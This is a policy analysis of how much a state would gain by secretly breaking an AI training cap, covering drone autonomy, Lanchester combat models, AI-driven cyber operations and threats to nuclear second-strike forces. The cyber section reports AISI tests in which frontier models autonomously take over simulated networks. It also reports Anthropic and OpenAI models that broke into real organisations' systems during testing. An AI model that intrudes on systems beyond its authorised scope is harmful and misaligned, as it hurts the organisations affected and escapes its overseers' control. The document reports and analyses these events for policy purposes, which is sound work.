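A remotely piloted drone sends pictures to a human operator, who steers it by radio. With terminal guidance, the operator still picks the target but software flies the last stretch. At higher levels of autonomy, the software also searches for targets and decides which to attack. If the Shenzhen understanding on human involvement has any effect, it would be mainly on those higher levels.

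The most immediate benefit is resistance to jamming. Suppose a unit launches 100 piloted drones and enemy jammers cut the radio link to 60 of them near the target. If 30 of the other 40 hit, the unit has 30 hits. Terminal guidance that let half of the jammed drones hit would raise the total to 60, and a better version that let two-thirds of them hit would raise it to 70. These figures are invented, but they show why going from no guidance to simple guidance can be worth more than going from simple to excellent.

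Autonomy also lets one person direct many drones. An army with 500 trained operators can fly 500 piloted drones at once, or 5,000 autonomous ones if each operator can supervise ten. The army is then likely to run short of drones before it runs short of operators.

Losing an uncrewed aircraft doesn't mean losing a pilot, so a commander can accept losses that would otherwise end a campaign. The aircraft also needs no ejection seat or life support. According to ScienceBlog's report on the RAND study of AI and future warfare, an air force can store a robotic aircraft for years like a missile and test it occasionally. A crewed fighter has to fly regularly in peacetime to keep its pilots in practice.

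### The evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test of drones so far, but much of it has been a test of remote control. Scharre, in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, a talk from September 2024, said that human pilots flew most of the drones on both sides and that jamming caused very high losses. He had watched a Ukrainian developer demonstrate terminal guidance on a firing range. The pilot locked on to a target and took his hands off the controls, and the drone flew into the target. The software, whose maker Scharre described as "essentially a guy in his garage", kept a patch of pixels in the centre of the picture and used no sophisticated machine learning.

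Scharre also mentioned a Ukrainian company that claimed to have used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, though nobody had independently verified the claim. He judged that the AI used in the fighting was several years behind the state of the art, since image classifiers, which identify what a picture shows, were already more than ten years old.

Russian equipment has since moved in the same direction. Russia showed an export version of its Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, at the 2025 Dubai Airshow. According to *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College, the drone has a range of 45 kilometres and can fly for 50 minutes, twice as long as before. The reconnaissance drone that works with it now uses machine vision to detect, identify and track targets automatically. The article attributes this progress to the pressure of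 constraints. Russia trains none of the leading frontier models, so its progress suggests that a state can build this kind of autonomy without one. However, Russia was advertising the drone to buyers, and a list of features does not show how often the system finds the right target under fire.

To measure what autonomy contributes, an analyst would need to compare the hit rate of drones with terminal guidance to that of similar piloted drones facing the same jamming. A second comparison would separate the effect of terminal guidance from that of software that picks its own targets. A total count of drone strikes combines all three kinds of drone, so a government that treats it as evidence for autonomy will overestimate autonomy's contribution, and may then overestimate what a secret model would add.

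The gain also depends on where the war is fought. Michael O'Hanlon, an American defence scholar, has argued that the war in Ukraine "revolutionized the close fight". Defense.info's *The Drone Wars and the Impact Force* accepts that cheap drones have taken over much of artillery's role and made it almost impossible to move unseen, but notes that this happened along a static front of 600 miles. In a war over Taiwan, by contrast, the Lancet's 45-kilometre range would cover only about a third of the Taiwan Strait at its narrowest point, and aircraft that can cross it and return cost far more than the small drones used in Ukraine.

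### Lanchester's square law

The usual mathematical argument for cheap drones in large numbers comes from Frederick Lanchester, a British engineer who studied air combat during the First World War. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, sets it out as follows. Let R and G be the number of red and green units still fighting. Each red unit destroys r green units in a given time, and each green unit destroys g red ones. The losses are then

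dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR.

Dividing one equation by the other removes time and leaves rR dR = gG dG. Integrating both sides shows that rR² − gG² stays constant throughout the battle. If it starts positive, it stays positive, so green reaches zero first and red wins. Each side's fighting strength is therefore its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers.

The number of units is squared because a side with twice as many units fires twice as many shots, and each of its units receives half as much of the enemy's fire. *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, another War College article, reports that machine guns and modern artillery made a force twice as large four times as deadly, when before it had been only twice as powerful.

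ScienceBlog's account of the RAND study applies the law to 300 autonomous jets, each nine times as lethal as an enemy aircraft, against 950 cheaper drones. The jets have a strength of 9 × 300² = 810,000 and the drones have 950² = 902,500, so the drones win. The number of drones left is the square root of the difference, √92,500, or about 304.

In Lanchester's equations, "nine" means that one jet kills nine times as fast as one drone. The number of drones lost for each jet also depends on how many of each are shooting. It begins at about 2.8 and averages 2.2 over the battle, in which the drones destroy 300 jets and lose 646 of their own. ScienceBlog describes the jets as killing nine enemies for every one they lose, but if that held throughout the battle, they would destroy all 950 drones for a loss of about 106 jets and win easily.

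The ratio comes from 1945, when, according to ScienceBlog, the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang. The square law implies that three times as many Mustangs would have been enough to match it. The RAND researchers think nine to one is probably about as large a lead in quality as a state can achieve against a sophisticated rival.

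They also estimate that China's crewed J-20 fighter would cost 4.7 times as much as a robotic aircraft similar to the American XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that ratio, 950 drones cost as much as 202 fighters, so the winning side in the example would have spent about a third less than the losing side. The comparison is loose because the 300 jets in the example are also robots and might be cheaper than a J-20. More generally, if both sides spend the same amount, the cheaper aircraft win as long as the other side's lead in quality is smaller than the square of the cost ratio, which here is about 22.

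Under the square law, a modest secret improvement in quality can decide a battle between equals, but a rival who learns of it early enough can offset it cheaply by building more drones. Suppose two states each have 1,000 identical drones, and one breaks the treaty by secretly training a model that makes its own drones 25 per cent more effective. In a fight to the finish, the violator would destroy the other force and have about 447 drones left. The other state could have drawn level by building 118 more drones before the war.

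### Where the law fails

Lanchester's equations assume that every unit can fight every enemy unit from the start. If the 950 drones arrive in two equal waves, and the jets destroy the first before the second appears, the jets win instead. Their strength falls from 810,000 to 584,375 after the first wave and to 358,750 after the second, and about 200 jets survive. MacKay shows that splitting a force into equal parts that fight one after another divides its strength by the number of parts. Drones with short ranges, scattered launch sites or slow crews could easily arrive in parts.

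Crowding has a similar effect. When a few very capable units face a great many weak ones, the strong units find targets at once, while most of the weak ones have no room to attack. MacKay adjusts the equations for this case, though he means them for a more extreme mismatch than 300 jets against 950 drones. With those numbers, about 229 drones would be left when the jets had lost half their force, and the jets would go on to win.

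Adding more drones also cannot make up for weapons with too short a range. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) simulated one swarm of drones defending against another. When the range of the defenders' weapons was below a critical value, the effect was like making the attacking swarm 10 to 100 times larger. The simulation covers only one scenario with one set of flight rules, but it suggests that the remedy is a longer-ranged weapon, which is a hardware improvement.

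A drone that explodes on its target can attack only once, which breaks another of Lanchester's assumptions. The War College article on drones also cites Hughes's salvo equations, which naval planners use for missile exchanges. In their simplest form, they subtract the missiles that the defence can stop from those that would otherwise hit. If a ship's defences can stop 80 drones, then 100 accurate drones score 20 hits and 120 score 40, so a fifth more drones doubles the damage. Better guidance can do the same if it raises the number on target from 100 to 120, but once nearly every drone is on target, only more drones will help.

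The square law also has a poor record with real battles. MacKay reports that it does not fit the data from Kursk, the 1943 tank battle, very well, which he thinks is to be expected because it is hard to collect good figures in a constant, planless mêlée. He cites an analysis of many battles by D. S. Hartley, which implies that strength grew with numbers to the power of about 0.7, rather than the 2 in Lanchester's law. At that rate, matching the 300 jets would take roughly 6,900 drones. Other studies have found very different values, and MacKay concludes that such formulas are of little use for predicting a particular battle.

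The supposed limit on quality is also open to doubt. Vernon, in *Imagining the Drone Air Force*, a personal blog, points out that air combat often ends with ten or twenty losses on one side for each loss on the other, and that the American F-15 has shot down 104 aircraft without losing any. These loss ratios do not convert directly into Lanchester's measure, and many of the losers were much weaker opponents. But they do show that better pilots, missiles and radar can together give a large advantage. If a secret model could produce an advantage on that scale, greater numbers would do much less to offset it.

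### American and Chinese programmes

The US military is organising to use autonomous weapons in large numbers. On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, counts it as the twelfth US combatant command, the headquarters that run military operations. Two weeks later, Myers and Tucker (2026) reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* that a four-star officer will lead it and each service will set up its own component.

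The command does not exist yet, and the Pentagon does not expect to create it until about a year after the announcement, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. Until then, an office for unmanned systems will prepare for it through Project Agincourt, a programme that brings soldiers together with entrepreneurs and moves spending decisions closer to front-line units. The memo that created the office, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems*, also gives it oversight of two existing bodies, Joint Interagency Task Force 401 and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

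The Pentagon's budget request for 2027 includes about $54 billion for the Autonomous Warfare Group, nearly 240 times the roughly $226 million it previously received. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, puts the total for drones and defences against them at nearly $74 billion. Congress may not approve the full request, and an organisation that grows so fast may struggle to spend the money well.

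Hegseth said little about better models when he gave his reasons for the new command. He said that Ukraine's lesson was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt". Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, describes the command's purpose as fixing a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. The Pentagon's AI strategy gives more weight to the models themselves. The Department of War (2026) calls the military use of AI a race "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation". One of the strategy's projects, Swarm Forge, is a competition to find and test tactics for fighting with and against drone swarms, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents to help manage battles and plan campaigns.

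Spending on China's "intelligentization" programme is harder to measure, because China's published defence budget has no separate line for drones to compare with the Pentagon's request. Outsiders can, however, observe its civilian drone industry. The Chinese company DJI dominates the hobby market, and many small military drones are based on hobby models. American forces do not want to depend on DJI, so they pay far more for drones made in the United States, which often still contain Chinese parts.

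### How much a frontier model would add

A small drone's chip shares a battery with the motors, so it can run only smaller models than a container of computers near the front could. A frontier model could guide the drone only over a radio link, which would restore the vulnerability to jamming that autonomy was supposed to remove. Training a small vision model takes a tiny fraction of the compute that a frontier model needs, so a cap set at the frontier would not affect it. The pause in capability research might affect it if the definition of capability were broad enough to include machine vision, and a state could then disguise forbidden research as work on drones.

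Good data for these small models comes from flying. In his talk, Scharre cited the self-driving car company Waymo, which had driven more than 10 million miles without a driver and 20 billion in simulation. An air force could use the same method with drones without breaking the treaty. A larger training run could not easily replace a state's years of combat footage.

A secret frontier model could still help from a distance by writing and testing flight software faster, generating training examples for the small models, or searching simulated battles for tactics that no officer has thought of. The search for tactics, which is the aim of Swarm Forge, seems the most promising, because a surprising tactic could undermine the conditions on which the square law depends. If the model found a reliable way to make an enemy swarm arrive in two waves, it would halve that swarm's strength without the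 state having to build anything. But specialised programs trained in simulators can also search for tactics, and the enemy can copy a tactic once it appears in battle.

In the near future, breaking the cap seems likely to add much less to autonomous weapons than factories, batteries, explosives and modest onboard software. This is a judgement, because no public trial compares drones developed with a frontier model against drones developed with the best permitted one. It is firmest for small attack drones and weakest for large combat aircraft, which can carry more computing power and face more complicated decisions.

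### If industry decides the outcome

On one view, the treaty is almost irrelevant to drone warfare because mass production favours whichever state has the industry. The square law supports this view, since it implies that a state whose rival builds three times as many drones needs nine times the quality to keep up. If the RAND researchers are right about the ceiling on quality, a state that falls too far behind in numbers cannot recover through better software, secret or otherwise.

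American industry has long moved in the opposite direction. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* describes a 1979 study by the defence official Norman Augustine, who found that the cost of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. He joked that by 2054 the whole defence budget would buy one aircraft. The Pentagon calls the attempt to reverse this trend "affordable mass". Benitez (2026), in *From Slogan to Standard*, traces the phrase to a 2021 idea about munitions. According to the paper, the Air Force adopted it in 2023 for cheaper, semi-autonomous aircraft that would fly beside crewed fighters.

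The industrial view goes too far if it assumes that output is fixed. A frontier model could slowly raise production in drone factories, as it could in missile factories, and the square law would magnify the gain because a force's strength rises with the square of its numbers. But even if a state could easily hide the model that designed new factories, it would find the factories hard to hide from satellites.

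The view also leaves out how the two states would see the treaty. China could keep to the cap and still benefit from its drone industry. If the United States could not match Chinese production, it would have more reason to seek an advantage in quality, and so to break the cap. But its weaker production would also limit what it gained, because better software does little for an air force that cannot replace its losses.

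## Estimating the gain in cyber operations

In a cyber operation, a state breaks into another state's computers to steal information, disrupt the machinery those computers control, or leave a way back in. Most of the work is reading code, finding mistakes in it and writing more code, and frontier models are good at all three. Factories, munitions and flight times kept the gain from a forbidden model small in targeting and drones, but they matter much less here.

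### From a stronger model to a working capability

A violator could use its secret model for cyber operations in the data centre that trained it, without building new hardware or shrinking the model to fit on a drone. It could also run as many copies as its chips allowed, whereas a human specialist takes years to train. In the RAND paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argued that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic results of cyber operations. He expects AI to expand those results mainly by easing the shortage.

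Few people need to know about the model, either. Small Wars Journal's *Financial Times* (2026), which summarizes that newspaper's reporting, says that about six Anthropic engineers work inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, to adapt the company's restricted model, Mythos, for intelligence work. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s powerful Mythos AI reportedly breached ‘almost all’ NSA classified systems*, the newspaper's sources said that this work could extend to entering Chinese and Iranian networks. Nobody has confirmed that the NSA uses Mythos for attacks. But if the staffing figure is right, a few people with security clearances can put a frontier model to use, while Maven has more than 100,000 users.

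The violator could also gain in peacetime by using access to a rival's networks to read its plans or sabotage a forbidden training run. An intruder in a ministry's network may go unnoticed for months, and the government behind it can deny responsibility. Even if the victim finds the intruder, the break-in is weak evidence of a treaty violation, because a skilled human team or a permitted model might have found the same way in.

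### Why the gain is hard to store

An attacker can lose access to a network overnight when the owner updates the software, changes a password or replaces a machine, whereas an army can keep a missile for years. Using the access also often reveals it. As a rough rule, an attacker's stock of secret flaws equals the number it finds each month multiplied by the average number of months before someone fixes them. An attacker that finds ten a month, each lasting six months, has about 60. If the defender learns to fix them in an average of two months, the stock falls to 20, and the attacker must find 30 a month to restore it. The lasting asset is therefore the model that finds new flaws, though its value falls as the defender's own tools improve.

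The effects are also hard to predict. A commander can test a missile on a range but cannot rehearse an attack on a rival's actual network without risking discovery. Some attacks do nothing, and others spread far beyond their targets. NotPetya, Russian malware released in Ukraine in 2017, reached companies around the world and forced the shipping firm Maersk to rebuild much of its network.

Cyber operations have had modest results in war so far. In a 2022 article cited by CNAS (2025), the political scientists Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke sought to explain why cyber attacks had played so small a part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Sulmeyer likewise judged that publicly known operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations. Successful spying usually stays secret, so the public record understates what states have gained from it. The record is more reliable for sabotage, because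 victims tend to notice it. A government planning to break the treaty could therefore expect better intelligence with some confidence, but it could not rely on a cyber attack to cut power at the right time and for long enough to matter.

### What the British tests measured

The best public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. In one of its tests, a model tries to take over a cyber range, a simulated company network, called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

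In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. The later version of Mythos Preview also finished a range built around industrial control systems in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier version had failed to do.

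These results allow a comparison between a compliant state and a violator, which was missing for targeting and drones. If a treaty had capped models at the level of Opus 4.6, a compliant state's model would have finished none of its ten attempts, while a violator's newer Mythos would have finished six. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would appear in only about one in a hundred comparisons. The improvement from three to six between the two versions of Mythos is less certain, since luck alone would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time.

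That improvement came without a new model release, so a violator might get a stronger attacker by continuing to train a model it already has. If the extra training were small, it would break the working example's second limit, the pause in capability research, without exceeding the cap on training runs.

A compliant state could recover some of the difference by running its permitted models for longer. AISI allowed each attempt up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and performance was still improving at that limit. The treaty restricts training but does not limit token use. However, AISI found that newer models benefit more from additional tokens, so the state with newer models would still have an advantage if both states used many tokens.

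AISI has also tracked the length of tasks that models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the previous November. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. If a violator kept up the 4.7-month pace for a year while its rival stood still, its models could handle tasks about six times as long, or nearly three times as long at the eight-month pace. A secret programme would probably progress more slowly than an industry working in the open with all the chips it can buy.

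None of these tests resembles an attack on a guarded military network. The ranges are small, with no active defenders and few defensive tools. The model starts with access to the network and faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, but that the tests could not show whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

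Even a small chance of being caught at each step could greatly reduce an attacker's success rate. If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, completing 6 attempts in 10 would require a success rate of about 98.4 per cent at each step. If defenders also had a 5 per cent chance of catching and expelling the intruder at each step, the share of successful attacks would fall from 60 per cent to about 12 per cent. That might be enough for a spy agency with hundreds of possible targets, but not for an air force that needs to disable a particular radar network on a particular night.

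### Evidence from newer models and real networks

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named GPT-6 Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. Under the framework's 2025 edition, a model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. This definition covers the hardened targets that AISI's ranges lacked. However, the designation is OpenAI's judgement of its own product, and companies have reason to err towards a higher classification, so it does not prove that Astra could defeat a military network.

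Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that three Anthropic models accidentally broke into the systems of three organisations during security exercises. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents when it reviewed more than 141,000 test runs. They show that some of the models' skill in exercises carries over to real networks, though these may have been poorly defended. They can't be used to calculate a success rate, because the review included runs that could not reach outside systems.

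Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that, during testing, its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion almost instantly with the help of AI agents. This supports the assumption that a defender with good models can catch an attacker during a long operation, though one case cannot show how often that would happen.

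### The statement attributed to General Rudd

In June 2026 a much stronger claim spread, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the classified American systems that testers tried it on within hours. Most accounts attribute the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, but the earliest public source is Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June, Warner said Rudd had told him that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours".

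Neither Rudd's original words nor the results of the test appear to be public. The Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026) links to a video of the hearing but prints only Senator Elizabeth Warren's statement and her questions to the witnesses. The NSA declined to comment, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report. Warner was also using the test to argue for mandatory evaluation of models before release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026).

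The Economist quoted Warner on 14 June, and social media users spread the quotation as news that an AI had hacked the NSA. According to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*, Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, then said that it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that he should have added caveats. He also posted that an American official had told him Warner misunderstood Rudd, as Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported. The work was an authorised security test of internal networks.

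A US official gave the Associated Press a narrower version on 23 June. The official said that Mythos had found certain vulnerabilities in highly secure systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. This account also rests on one unnamed person. The campaigner Andrea Miotti wrongly wrote in Persuasion that Rudd had confirmed the claim, and Tom's Hardware wrongly dated the test to 11 June, the day of the hearing.

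The official's version still matters for the treaty because, if it is accurate, a frontier model quickly found flaws that the owners of some of the world's most carefully guarded networks had missed. But it does not show that a foreign attacker, working from outside without the owners' permission, could have got in.

### Offence and defence

When a model finds a software flaw, an attacker can exploit it or a defender can fix it. In the RAND study of four military contests, Burdette and colleagues expect defenders to gain in the long run because AI can remove the flaws that attackers depend on. They advise American forces to use AI for cyber resilience, the ability to keep working under attack. The Irregular Warfare Initiative also predicts a long-term advantage for defenders, but it sees opportunities for attackers first.

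Others doubt that a single answer is possible. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) gathered nine published arguments for an offensive advantage and nine for a defensive one. It added 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict from a collection that Jervis helped to compile, and examined how AI might change each. The paper concluded that AI would help attackers in some respects and defenders in others, and leave some parts of cyber conflict unchanged.

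A small model shows how both forecasts in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's article could be right. Let states A and B each run software with 1,000 flaws. A's model finds a share *a* of the flaws in either country's software, and B's finds a share *b*. Each state fixes every flaw it finds at home, and one model's failure to find a flaw says nothing about whether the other will find it. The number of flaws in A's systems that B knows about and A has not fixed is then

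1,000 × (1 − *a*) × *b*.

| Share A finds | Share B finds | Flaws exposed in A | Flaws exposed in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 160 | 160 |
| 40% | 20% | 120 | 320 |
| 40% | 40% | 240 | 240 |
| 80% | 80% | 160 | 160 |
| 95% | 95% | 48 | 48 |

When the two states' models are equally good, the number of exposed flaws rises until each model finds half of all flaws and then falls, so progress helps attackers at first and defenders later. A lead helps at every stage, because the leader fixes more of its own flaws and finds more of its rival's. If the leader's model finds 40 per cent of flaws and the rival's finds 20 per cent, the rival has nearly three times as many exposed flaws as the leader.

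Nobody knows what share of software flaws today's models find. The Next Web reported that in earlier evaluations Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Human reviewers had clearly missed many flaws, but we can't tell from these results how many the model missed too.

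The calculation optimistically assumes that defenders fix flaws as soon as they find them. Power stations and weapons often run old software that is hard to update, and programmers keep adding flaws with new code. Both problems would prolong the period in which attackers benefit. Defense One reported in June that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, expected frontier models to change the cyber threat sharply within months. AISI likewise described a critical window for strengthening defences.

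The leader's advantage is also limited in practice because rival states use many of the same commercial products, and when the maker issues a fix, both can install it. To keep a flaw open in its rival's systems, a violator would have to protect its own copies privately. It could do this for military software it wrote itself, but it could hardly protect every bank and hospital in the country without someone asking where the fixes came from.

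### Why a defensive state would want the banned model

The same table shows why a government that wants only to protect its own computers might break the treaty. Suppose permitted models find 20 per cent of flaws and a forbidden one finds 40 per cent. Cheating cuts A's exposed flaws from 160 to 120 if B complies, and from 320 to 240 if B cheats. A is therefore safer with the forbidden model whatever B does, but both are worse off if both cheat, with 240 exposed flaws each, than if both comply, with 160. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

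At a later stage, the treaty could leave both states with weaker cyber defences than they would have without it. If permitted models found 80 per cent of flaws and forbidden ones 95 per cent, each state would have 160 exposed flaws when both complied and only 48 when both cheated. Officials responsible for cyber defence could then sincerely argue against compliance.

Such officials would have allies outside government, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. On 12 June the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its more limited public version, and Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers. About 100 security specialists signed a protest letter that called it "dangerous" to take the best capabilities from defenders while adversaries advanced (Fortune, 2026). Allied governments had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in critical systems, according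 to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The administration lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Chatham House, *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals*, 2026).

The episode is an imperfect guide to a treaty, because the administration took away a model that people were already using, whereas the treaty in the working example would only prevent stronger ones. The letter's own text also weakens its case somewhat. According to the Associated Press, it described the Mythos models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and many signatories said they regularly used other models. If that is right, losing the best model would hurt a defender less than the protest implied, and so would complying with a cap set just below that model's level.

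The American government applies the defensive argument to the whole country. After the Shenzhen talks, Bessent said the laboratories' lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which The Straits Times reported are already being used in cyberattacks. The table partly supports him, because in it the state with the better model always has fewer exposed flaws than its rival.

However, a lead protects only the organisations that can use the better model. In April more than 40 companies and organisations received Mythos Preview early to strengthen their systems, but the main American cyber defence agency, CISA, was not among them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic later expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Hospitals and water companies outside such a programme would have to wait for someone else to find and fix the flaws in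 their software.

Beijing could make the same argument, since it has reason to fear the models that the NSA may be preparing to use on Chinese networks. If each government believes that only a lead will keep it safe, neither will be satisfied with a cap that holds them level, even if both comply.

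## Judging whether the combined advantage would be decisive

The gains in targeting, drones and cyber operations would reinforce one another in a war. Faster targeting helps an army more if it has plenty of drones, and breaking into a rival's air-defence computers helps more when aircraft are ready to fly through the gap. A government thinking of breaking the treaty would care about what these gains could achieve together, which might be a small saving or power over a nuclear-armed rival.

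### A scale of decisiveness

The scale below has four levels, each with a test that an outside analyst could at least partly apply.

| Level | What the lead changes | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal gain | Forces do the same work faster or more cheaply | The rival can make up the difference by ordinary spending, without changing its war plans |
| 2. Wins battles | One side keeps winning fights between forces of similar size and cost | Losses in combat or realistic exercises stay lopsided until the rival changes its equipment or tactics |
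| 3. Wins a conventional war between great powers | The rival cannot hold what it is fighting for, even after it adapts | War games produce the same winner under very different assumptions, and the rival stops planning to win without nuclear weapons |
| 4. Removes nuclear retaliation | The leader could strike first without suffering a devastating reply | The leader can locate every hidden weapon at any hour, and has the means to destroy or intercept them all |

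Only level 4 is a decisive advantage, because only at that level could the leading state impose terms on a nuclear-armed state. It is also the hardest level to observe, since a government would keep its tracking results secret. Outsiders would have to look for large new networks of sensors and interceptors, or for a rival that suddenly disperses its nuclear forces.

A gain at level 2 can decide a small war. The political scientist James Fearon noted in a RAND collection (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*) that early use of drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. The losing side was not a great power and had no nuclear weapons.

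Level 3 is worth less than it sounds when the loser has nuclear weapons. Fearon compared war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A crisis between nuclear states is closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war, and the side that cares more can outbid a stronger opponent. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power, yet they have failed to make it give up its nuclear weapons. A lead at level 3 might therefore win an island or a border province, but it would not let the winner march on the other side's capital. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly concluded that winning the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will not let the winner "rule the world" if AGI leaves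 nuclear deterrence intact.

### What AI would have to achieve against nuclear forces

Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike. In a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined whether AI could remove this capability. They discussed their argument with 80,000 Hours in March 2026. An attacker could try to remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all its weapons at once, disabling the networks that carry the order to launch, shooting down the missiles that survive, or combining these methods.

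Destroying missiles in silos has become easier without frontier models. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that better accuracy and sensors were making nuclear arsenals vulnerable. Their policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that one warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. At 90 per cent, firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and firing two at each would leave about two. Silos cannot move, so a state that wants its weapons to survive puts some of them where an attacker has to search for them.

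#### Submarines

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines, and modern ones are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. To find them all, an AI system would have to combine faint signals from across tens of millions of square miles, using sonar, detectors that sense the magnetic disturbance of a steel hull, and radar satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale (2026) argued in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country with a large lead in AI could afford such a network by the mid-2030s. In his scheme, satellites would spot a submarine briefly and underwater drones would then follow it.

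The defender can jam the attacker's sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can also keep their submarines near home, inside their own sensor networks. Winter-Levy cited the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

During the Cold War, the United States at times trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea, according to the Belfer Center brief. Winter-Levy agreed that American tracking was good from the 1960s to the 1980s, when Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but he thought it was never good enough for a disarming strike. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that misses even one may gain very little.

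#### Mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks, which hide in tunnels, under bridges and beneath netting. AI can search satellite pictures for them, but a picture shows only where a truck was when it was taken. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) reported in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that one company's 21 imaging satellites pass over a given place six times a day on average, and that the company plans to raise this to as many as 30. Thirty evenly spaced passes would leave gaps of 48 minutes. In that time, a truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour could travel up to 48 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 7,200 square kilometres. Halving the gap would cut that area to a quarter, so extra satellites help a great deal.

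A defender can counter efforts to track its mobile missiles. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, MacDonald (2023) argued that earlier studies had assumed crews would operate their launchers badly, and that simple changes would keep the missiles safe. Crews can move during gaps in satellite coverage, drive faster, hang netting over roads or send out decoys. None of these measures needs a frontier model, so a state that fears for its launchers can protect them without breaking the treaty.

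#### Why 95 per cent is not enough

Suppose a state has 100 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average, five launchers survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.3 per cent against each launcher. If the defender added another 100 launchers and the attacker's success rate stayed at 95 per cent, the chance of destroying all 200 would be about one in 28,500.

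The assumption of independence matters a great deal. The cases below all leave five survivors on average.

| How the outcomes are linked | Chance that no launcher survives |
|---|---|
| The attacker can follow only 95 launchers at a time | 0% |
| Each outcome is independent | 0.6% |
| The success rate is 99% on good days and 91% on equally common bad days | 18% |
| The tracking system works perfectly 95% of the time and otherwise fails completely | 95% |

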